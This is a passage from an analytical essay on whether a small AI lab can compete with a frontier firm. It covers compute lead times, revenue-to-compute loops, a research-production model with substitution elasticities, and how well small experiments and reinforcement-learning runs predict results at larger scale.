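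The chips need power and a building. SpaceX's first Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer known in September 2025, drew about 300 megawatts, and a site with more than a million GPUs could need over a gigawatt. The Information cites an estimate from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

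Labs also have to manufacture some of their training data. For reinforcement learning, they need *training environments*, practice tasks with a way to score the result, such as a copy of an office program where the model has to complete an assignment. Ho expects poor labs to need their own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, because training on a stronger model's outputs doesn't teach everything that trial and error does. Patel sees these environments as a possible sign of failure, since a model that could learn like a person wouldn't need a special course in using Excel. Amodei replies that companies build them to make models generalize, not to teach every skill separately. Both sides agree that labs now need many environments, but they disagree about whether a better learning method would make most of them unnecessary.

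Finally, a large training run needs engineers who can keep it going. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average, and one failure stops the whole calculation. A run on 100 chips would stop about every 18 days, and a run on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. Engineers therefore have to save the model's progress often, replace failed machines quickly and move data between the chips fast enough to keep them busy. A small lab can hire people who know how to do this, but they may have had little chance to practise at that scale outside a large firm.

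### Why money can't buy compute immediately

The delay between deciding to spend and having a finished model depends on the size of the investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Investment in compute | What the lab depends on | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs | about 6 months |
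| $3 billion | building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new, cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. More money only partly shortens this, because many steps have to happen in order and depend on suppliers with their own queues. Equipment for a chip factory, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The manufacturer then has to install the machines and learn to produce chips with few defects. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and permits can add to that.

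Investors also cause delays. They don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they prefer to pay for a smaller one, see how the product sells and then decide about the next. Each decision has to wait for the previous project, and the projects take longer as they grow. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

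Data centers can be built faster. Colossus took 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. A company can open a site one building at a time or apply for permits before it has the funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much extra money speeds up construction. It also forecast that compute growth would soon slow, but the spending figures so far don't show this. In early 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest data center companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion. Spending was higher by the third quarter.

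In the growth reading, these delays help the small lab. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, or about $190 million a year. Ten times that is $1.9 billion, which MiniMax could turn into working chips in roughly six months to two years. Anthropic now spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and a hundred times that is about $4 trillion, far beyond the last row of the table. The lab would complete its increase years before the firm did. But the firm would add compute in the meantime, and even a fourfold increase in the first year would add far more than the lab's entire tenfold increase.

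### The loop from revenue to compute

If a better model attracts more customers, the firm can spend the added revenue on chips for its next model. This loop could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. These figures seem to be annualized rates at the end of each year, since Epoch AI puts actual revenue for 2025 at $4.5 billion. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and now spends at about 90 times that rate.

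One test of the loop is how much of a lab's research compute its customers pay for. The table compares each lab's spending on research compute with its revenue minus the cost of the compute that serves customers. The figures for Anthropic are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections.

| Lab and period | Revenue, $ million | Left after serving customers, $ million | Research compute, $ million | Share covered |
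|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 4,100 | 44% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 53 | 15 | 142 | 11% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | 27 | 18 | 183 | 10% |

So in 2025, investors still paid for most of the research compute at all three labs. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion of revenue left after paying to serve its customers, perhaps twice what it spent on compute for research and other internal use. It still had to pay salaries and other costs out of that, but at least one firm can now fund its research compute from revenue.

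The loop could break if serving customers became too expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) called this a structural problem, because every new customer needs more compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that someone who uses AI ten times more costs the provider roughly ten times more, even on a flat monthly subscription. Anthropic spent only about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which makes this less worrying, but competition could still force prices down.

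Debt and long commitments are a more serious weakness. Companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in revenue expects tenfold growth and commits to $80 billion of compute for next year. Even fivefold growth would leave it $30 billion short before paying salaries. Amodei gave this kind of risk as his reason for spending cautiously, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. A small lab funded by investors, with few commitments, can survive a bad forecast more easily.

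A cautious firm can run out of compute instead. Anthropic's customers met usage limits and outages in 2026, and Parekh's *AI* describes the company turning to SpaceX's Colossus for more capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Until new data centers open, a firm can serve more customers only by taking chips from research, so success can temporarily slow its research. A lab without customers avoids this problem, but it won't have customer revenue when the new data centers open.

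It is less clear whether a shortage of capital will stop the loop. The Information describes capital as the main emerging bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from companies that rent out computing capacity. Those companies must finance their buildings long before they collect all the rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Both could be right, since a leading lab can probably raise money on better terms than its suppliers. A small lab with hardly any revenue depends more on investors' confidence.

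### Can a small lab simply rent scale?

A sceptic could object that none of this gives the firm a special advantage, because compute is a commodity. The lab can pay someone who has a power plant instead of building one. There is plenty of compute outside the leading labs, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If anyone with money can rent chips, the lasting differences between labs should come from their people and ideas.

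The objection holds for small amounts of compute. When Epoch AI studied lead times in 2025, Google's cloud customers could reserve chips a few days ahead or less. A thousand H100s running for two months provide about 10^24 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But Amazon's standard reservations were limited to 512 GPUs and, at first, to two weeks. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's chips would need about 340 times as many GPUs, all year.

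Larger amounts of compute can also be rented, but on different terms. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, so a lab can reach the frontier without owning its data center. xAI tried to arrange its cluster for Grok 3 through Oracle, then built its own because that was faster. A deal of this size takes a long time to negotiate, and the owner of the chips has to believe the tenant can pay for years. Safe Superintelligence got its large increase through a partnership with Nvidia, one of its investors, rather than by buying compute on the open market.

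The more basic reply is that the large firm can rent compute too. An open market lets a lab with a good reputation get from 1 unit of compute to 10, which may be all it needs to test its ideas, but it does not close the gap with a firm that has ten times as much to spend. When chips are scarce, that firm can also outbid the lab for the next batch.

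## The comparison worked through in a model of research

The size of the firm's advantage depends on how well extra compute turns into better methods. Charles Jones introduced an equation for this in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adapts it to AI labs. The equation reduces the dispute over whether the bottleneck is scientific or industrial to the values of a few parameters.

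### The research equation

In Whitfill and Wu's version,

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

A is the efficiency multiplier of a lab's methods, and dA/dt is how fast that multiplier rises. K is research compute, and L is the number of researchers, which could include AI systems that do research. F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort. θ (theta) is the progress per unit of effort, so a lab with better judgement about what to try has a higher θ.

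φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. With φ = 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth, such as a tripling every year. With φ = 0, constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year. Going from 1 to 2 doubles efficiency, but going from 10 to 11 improves it by only 10%. Whenever φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find.

λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. A manufacturer who doubles every input can at least make the same goods twice. But a second research team that discovers the same algorithm has added almost nothing, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out. With λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed. With λ = 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort.

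The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is inside F. If compute and researchers have equal weights,

F = (½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = 0, the formula gives the smaller of the two inputs. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 2KL/(K + L), which stays close to the smaller input. As σ approaches 1 it becomes √(K·L), and for perfect substitutes it is the ordinary average, (K + L)/2.

### Ten times and a hundred times more compute

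In the growth reading, K = L = 1 represents each party's own starting point, so its research effort also starts at 1. The lab's compute then grows tenfold and the firm's a hundredfold, while each keeps the researchers it had. At σ = 0.5, the lab's effort rises to 2 × 10 / 11 = 1.82 and the firm's to 2 × 100 / 101 = 1.98.

| σ | Lab's research effort (10× compute) | Firm's research effort (100× compute) | Limit with unlimited compute | Higher θ the lab needs to improve as fast |
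|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.09× |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 1.5× |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 3.2× |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none | 7.7× |
| perfect substitutes | 5.5 | 50.5 | none | 9.2× |

The last column takes λ = 1 and assumes that both parties were equally efficient, and improving equally fast, before the increase.

At σ = 0.5, the lab gets most of the possible benefit from its first tenfold increase in compute. The firm's further tenfold increase adds only 9% to research effort, which a lab with slightly better judgement could make up for. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, the lab's researchers would have to be more than nine times as productive to match the firm.

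Hiring changes the result much more at low σ than at high σ, because when σ is low, extra compute adds little without more researchers to come up with ideas worth testing. Suppose the lab also doubles its research staff. At σ = 0.5 its effort rises to 3.3, against the firm's 1.98, so doubling the staff outweighs the firm's tenfold advantage in added compute. At σ = 1 the lab reaches only 4.5 against the firm's 10, and with perfect substitutes it reaches 6 against 50.5.

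The figures in the lab's column also apply to the level reading if the lab's compute and staff are in balance and the firm has the same staff but ten times the compute. The firm's research effort is then 1.82 times the lab's at σ = 0.5, 3.2 times at σ = 1, and 5.5 times if compute and staff are perfect substitutes.

Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's weight at about 0.67, their guess at its share of labs' research spending. With that weight and σ = 1, research effort rises by a factor of 4.7 for the lab and 22 for the firm. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) fully adopts the industrial view and makes experimental compute the only research input, partly to keep the model simple. Research effort then rises by a factor of 10 for the lab and 100 for the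 firm.

The firm's numbers at high σ are probably too generous. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's model describes economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and that it has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Trammell explains that there must be a limit because some steps in each training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next. Extra chips let a firm run more experiments side by side, but they don't shorten these sequences. A hundredfold jump in compute would run into such limits sooner than a tenfold one.

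### Which input is scarce

Compute and researchers play the same role in F, so when σ is low, whichever is scarcer holds back progress. Low σ corresponds to the scientific bottleneck, and high σ to the industrial one, only because the calculation starts with the two inputs in balance.

Suppose a lab starts with far too little compute for its staff (K = 0.01, L = 1). At σ = 0.5, ten times more compute raises its research effort 9.2 times, and a hundred times more raises it 50.5 times. These gains are as large as the firm's gains under perfect substitution. The scientific bottleneck therefore requires both low σ and a lab that already has enough compute to keep its researchers busy. The industrial bottleneck can come from low σ with too little compute, or from high σ, which lets a firm use more compute to make up for a shortage of ideas.

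If σ was equally low in both years, Sutskever could have been right to want more chips in 2017 and ideas in 2025.

Large labs seem to be short of both inputs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) notes that they pay top researchers very high salaries and that these researchers keep asking for more compute. If σ were very low and either input were plentiful, labs would pay little for more of it. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers said compute for experiments would probably limit progress even if labs had unlimited cognitive labour. But they listed ways to learn more from limited compute, such as designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale and choosing projects more carefully. The more researchers can learn from the same compute in these ways, the higher σ is.

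Davidson bases a first guess at σ on other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, and economists' estimates generally correspond to values between about 0.45 and 0.87. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is higher. Most of the estimates measure what happens within a short time, before a company can reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and they often come from cases where the mix changed by only about a factor of two. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, an option that a washing-machine factory, for example, doesn't have.

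A reader of that essay raised a stronger objection to low σ. Since AlexNet in 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, while frontier research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs started in balance, multiplying compute by 100 million and researchers by 10,000 would bring research effort so close to its limit that another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 0.01%, which labs would hardly pay billions for. Davidson accepted the argument against the simple model, but thought it weaker if the relevant input is large experiments, because their number hasn't grown nearly as much as compute.

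### How long a lead in research lasts

The table of research efforts gives each party's speed just after the increase. Later progress depends on φ. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, an organization whose effort stays at its new level adds a fixed amount to A every year. The ratio of the firm's efficiency to the lab's eventually settles at the ratio of their efforts, which is 1.09 at σ = 0.5 and 3.2 at σ = 1. The firm's lead in methods stops growing because the firm reaches the harder discoveries first.

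In general, the lasting ratio is the ratio of their efforts raised to the power λ/(1 − φ), an exponent economists call the return to research. Rough estimates put this return close to 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's compute, staff and efficiency give 0.96. When they use the number of published papers as the input, their central estimate is above 1, but the uncertainty is large in both directions. Both methods miss some of the research that labs borrow from outside.

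With a return of 1, a lab needs ten times the firm's research effort, or researchers who are ten times as productive, to gain a lasting tenfold lead in efficiency. With a return of 2, it would need only about three times as much, because the lead in efficiency would be the square of the lead in effort. So a small lab has more to gain from good researchers in a field where past discoveries make the next ones easier.

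### Adding the final training run

A model's effective compute also depends on the size of its final training run, and a firm can use its chips for that run even when they don't help its research.

In the growth reading, the firm ends up with a hundred times the lab's training compute. If the two also started out equally efficient and the return to research is 1, the firm eventually has about 316 times the lab's effective compute at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5 it has about 109 times as much, nearly all of it from the larger training run, since its methods are only 9% more efficient. So a shortage of ideas can make the two almost equal at research and still leave the firm with a much better model.

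For the lab to catch up, its efficiency has to grow faster than the firm's. Let G be the firm's advantage in training compute, and suppose the lab's efficiency grows by a factor g(lab) each year and the firm's by g(firm). If both start with equally efficient methods, the firm's advantage after t years is

G · (g(firm) / g(lab))^t.

The lab draws level when this equals 1, which takes

t = ln G / ln(g(lab) / g(firm)) years.

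A reasonable value for the firm is 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the yearly gain, all between about 3 and 4. If the lab's value is 6, it halves the gap each year, so it closes a tenfold gap in 3.3 years and a hundredfold gap in 6.6 years. If the lab's value is 4, it needs 8 years and 16 years.

These times assume that the compute gap stays the same. If the firm's training compute grows fourfold a year and the lab's only threefold, the lab's faster gains in algorithmic efficiency (sixfold a year against threefold) close the gap much more slowly. The lab's effective compute then grows 18-fold a year and the firm's 12-fold, so closing a tenfold gap takes 5.7 years.

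If both sides learn every new method at once, g(lab) equals g(firm), so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the lab never catches up. This matches Epoch AI's point about shared methods.

Some estimates of efficiency growth look much more favourable to a follower. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A lab whose efficiency grew 16-fold a year, against the firm's threefold, would close a tenfold gap in about 17 months. But that rate applies to matching a capability that another model already has, so it shouldn't be expected to continue once the lab has caught up.

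Keeping up 6 against 3 is also harder than it looks from the formula, because with a return to research of 1, the lab's research effort, adjusted for the quality of its researchers, has to grow sixfold a year while the firm's grows threefold. In the growth reading, a lasting match requires methods a hundred times as efficient as the firm's. The lab's researchers would have to be about 109 times as productive as the firm's at σ = 0.5 and about 316 times at σ = 1, and both figures are larger than any plausible difference in talent.

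The best argument for the small lab is that discoveries come at irregular intervals. A single finding of the kind Sutskever is looking for could multiply the lab's own A by 10 or 100. The lab would then need only enough time to use the finding before the firm learns how it works, rather than researchers who are a hundred times as productive every year.

### What labs' spending implies about σ

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ for frontier AI research from data. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

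They didn't measure discoveries. They looked at what the companies bought as prices changed, assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for the research it wanted to do. Under that assumption,

ln(K / L) = σ · ln(w / r) + constant,

where w is a researcher's wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, compute takes a growing share of the research budget as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, its share shrinks.

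Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose proportionally more than that relative price fell. The estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. If this estimate is right, compute can replace researchers quite easily. In the growth reading with equal weights, research effort rises by a factor of 4.6 for the lab and 35 for the firm.

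Whitfill and Wu then tried another measure of the compute input. Researchers who want to improve a frontier model may need experiments nearly as large as the model itself, and such experiments get more expensive as models grow. So they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford,

E = x · (research compute / training compute),

where x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ between these experiments and researchers is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for the data, it is indistinguishable from zero. Researchers and large experiments would then be useful only in fixed proportions.

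The two results come from the same spending. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their budgets towards compute, as they would if it could replace researchers. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

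The near-frontier result implies that E doesn't change if the lab expands both its research compute and its final training runs tenfold, or if the firm expands both a hundredfold. The firm can run no more near-frontier experiments, because each one is now a hundred times larger. Even if it kept its models small and ran a hundred times as many experiments, it would also need more researchers to benefit, because σ is near zero. The extra compute would make neither party faster at research, and the firm's advantage would come entirely from training a larger model.

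Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much research compute they used each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. The true ratio may be much higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Getting the ratio wrong by a constant factor wouldn't bias σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could.

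This assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through x, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Another problem is that they use training compute to help explain research compute per employee, but they calculated research compute from training compute. The same numbers are on both sides of the equation, so it is unsurprising that the equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

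The other data are patchy too. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Reasonable changes to the method also move the raw-compute estimate a lot. Using only the years from 2020 onward lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89, and a value below 1 would mean there is a limit to what extra compute can do. The near-frontier estimate stays at or below zero in these checks, and rises only to 0.13 when Whitfill and Wu use local wages to correct for other influences on both prices and spending.

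That consistency is a modest point in favour of the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu also argue for it on the grounds that including training compute should not have changed the estimate if the raw-compute version were correct. Davidson argues against it, because the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, as the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If such experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, and it didn't. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written later with seven other economists, Whitfill and Wu themselves describe the findings as inconclusive. A company could get a better answer by giving its own teams different amounts of compute.

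Much of the remaining disagreement is about x. Whitfill and Wu leave x fixed, which is harmless when the aim is to estimate σ. But a small lab could gain a lot by raising it. A lab with a tenth of the firm's research compute can run only a tenth as many experiments relevant to a model of the firm's size. If the lab can learn as much from experiments a tenth the size, it can run as many as the firm.

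## How large an experiment has to be

How much a small experiment reveals about a large model depends partly on the idea being tested. Labs' spending on experiments gives a first clue to how large those experiments must be, since a company that could learn everything from small tests would probably put most of its compute into the models it sells.

### What labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute whose cost the company was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days)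 and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 an hour). The low values give about $130 million and the high values nearly $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller companies. MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared it with the cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. They mostly had to work that cost out from the models' training compute:

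cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed a run achieves. They put utilization at 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the chips they assumed takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

By this method, final runs took 12.3% of Zhipu's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share depends on its video models, one of which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, or somewhat more if the research behind them is also excluded.

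The rest of the money paid for data generation and unreleased models as well as experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending. The figures are from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's more recent share filing, as Tom's Hardware describes it, doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

### Are the experiments necessary?

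One explanation for this spending is that anyone building a good model has to run many experiments. Another, which Denain and Wu discuss, is that exploration is expensive mainly for whoever goes first. A follower can read papers, hear rumours, study a rival's model or just learn that something is possible. A follower that could skip the exploration entirely could reproduce OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what they cost to develop. In the level reading, the lab's 10 units would then be enough for the final run of a firm that had used 100. But the lab would have a copy of a finished model, and the firm would already be working on the next one.

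If followers need to explore less, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Zhipu doesn't, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, aren't enough to settle the question. Either way, a lab that wants to overtake the firm with an original method has to do its own exploration, because nobody else has tried the method.

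Companies may also have spent more than they needed to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the comparison models in the paper. About half of the improvements needed no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

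Nine of the 36 used almost no compute in total. They rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so a researcher doesn't have to train a whole model to check them. But the check may need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett's longer list supports Sutskever's claim that great ideas needed little compute, but it also contains only successes. Barnett doesn't count failed experiments, or most of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. The improvements he lists also come from open models, and the closed labs that work at the largest scale may have made discoveries that needed more compute.

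The compute required per improvement has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding the nine. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A lab with a tenth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could still run more than 170 projects of that size at once. So a well-funded small lab probably has enough compute to discover a typical improvement, but it is less clear whether it has enough to confirm that the improvement works in a much larger model.

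### From small runs to large ones

Labs usually test an idea in stages. A team trains small models with and without it, drops the idea if nothing improves, and otherwise repeats the comparison with larger models. The team can then draw a scaling curve for each method and extend both curves to the size of the final run.

Suppose the lab divides its 10 units of compute roughly as OpenAI did, with 1 for the final run and 9 for tests. It could use 3 units for 300 tests at a hundredth of the final run's compute, 3 for 30 tests at a tenth, and 3 for three tests at the full amount. If the firm divides its 100 units the same way, it gets the same number of tests, each ten times larger. The lab can therefore find out what improves its own model as well as the firm can for its own. It is at a disadvantage only when it needs to know what would improve a model of the firm's size.

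Extrapolation can go wrong because the error curves of the old and new methods may cross. Suppose the error above the floor is 1/C^0.05 with the old method and 0.95/C^0.04 with the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the first experiment. In that experiment, the new method has 5% less error, which the old method would need 2.8 times more compute to match. At about 170 times the compute, the methods are equal. At 10,000 times, the new method's error is 0.66 and the old one's is 0.63, and the new method needs 2.8 times more compute to match the old one. This might happen if the new method builds in something that helps a small network but that a large one would have learned better for itself.

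The whole field once followed a misleading extrapolation, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers with more compute should increase a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) much faster than its training data. As a result, early language models, including GPT-3, were trained on too little data for their size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters, which matter most in small models.

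Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, think small experiments are more useful than people assume and that researchers tune them badly. Before each run, a researcher chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Only about 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% in models with 134 million, so the smallest models need the most thorough search. When the team tried 4 settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. A rough one appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one only with 256. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU, so even a university group can afford such a search.

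Lourie and colleagues tried the approach on an old question about the transformer: where to put the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle it. Lourie and colleagues reached today's standard answer with about 1,500 small runs, which together used as much compute as four or five runs of a one-billion-parameter model.

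The same example shows where extrapolation stops being reliable. The scaling laws, fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters, still worked at 268 million. Much further out, the prediction depends mainly on the floor of the curve, and estimates of the floor varied widely from one set of runs to another. The standard transformer design stays ahead if both designs share a floor, but if each has its own, the rejected design eventually overtakes the standard one, at sizes that nobody in the study tested.

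Another limitation, which may matter more to a small lab, is that Lourie and colleagues' method can test a change to the model but not a change to the data. They compare models by their prediction error, because models with equal error have similar abilities, but this holds only if all the models learn from the same data. Better data may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency, as the person who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject now thinks.

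Reinforcement learning has a different curve. A model's score on its tasks can't exceed 100%, and it often levels off lower than that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used over 400,000 GPU-hours, describes the score as

score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

The score starts at r₀ and approaches a ceiling, A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how sharply the score rises around that point. The study found that training recipes differ in their ceilings, but many details mainly affect how efficiently a model approaches its ceiling.

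A short test can therefore favour the wrong recipe. Suppose two recipes start at 20%, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 70% and gets halfway there after 4,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 40% to 30%. After 100,000, the second leads by 68% to 60%. Real recipes involve this trade-off too. Letting a model write longer answers raises the ceiling but slows the early gains, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

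A lab can avoid some of these mistakes by fitting the whole curve instead of comparing early scores. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted a curve to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve closely matched the rest of the run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $200,000, which a small lab can easily afford.

Predictions across larger increases in compute have been tested less. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted its laws to small and medium compute budgets and checked each one separately at 10 times the compute. Separate checks at 100 times would have taken too much compute, so the researchers did one large run with the recommended settings and compared its score with the prediction. A single run can show that those settings worked, but not that other settings would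 have done worse.

### When a small model shows nothing

All of these methods assume that a small model shows at least a weak version of the effect. Some abilities may not appear until a model is good enough. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. If it makes 64 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, almost every problem produces at least one correct answer to learn from. If the chance is one in a million, only about one problem in 16,000 does, and a researcher might conclude that the training method doesn't work.

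A researcher interviewed by Forethought gave a similar example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, no number of experiments on GPT-2 would have shown how useful the method would be with larger models.

Training a model to reason probably has a threshold too, but it is well below the size of the largest models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high school students. The table gives some of them:

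| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | reinforcement learning with another recipe, VAPO | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% |
| MiMo, 7 billion parameters | reinforcement learning | 56.4% |
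| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | reinforcement learning | 36.7% |

A small lab could see from models of this size that reinforcement learning works and that some recipes are better than others, but it could still have underestimated the method. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did much worse than distillation on a model with 32 billion parameters. On the far larger DeepSeek-V3, it reached 71% and produced the kind of model that others could distil from.

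Very small models can also seem to improve when they haven't. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that other teams had trained by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One team had reported gains of 10% to 15% on mathematics tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Only one of the models, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across the tests.

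An experiment probably needs a starting model that is capable enough, not one with a particular number of parameters. The lab can use a published model such as Qwen2.5 instead of training its own, which makes many experiments on reasoning cheap. But if an ability appears only in models stronger than any published one, the lab has to pay for a stronger model before it can start.

### What researchers say limits them

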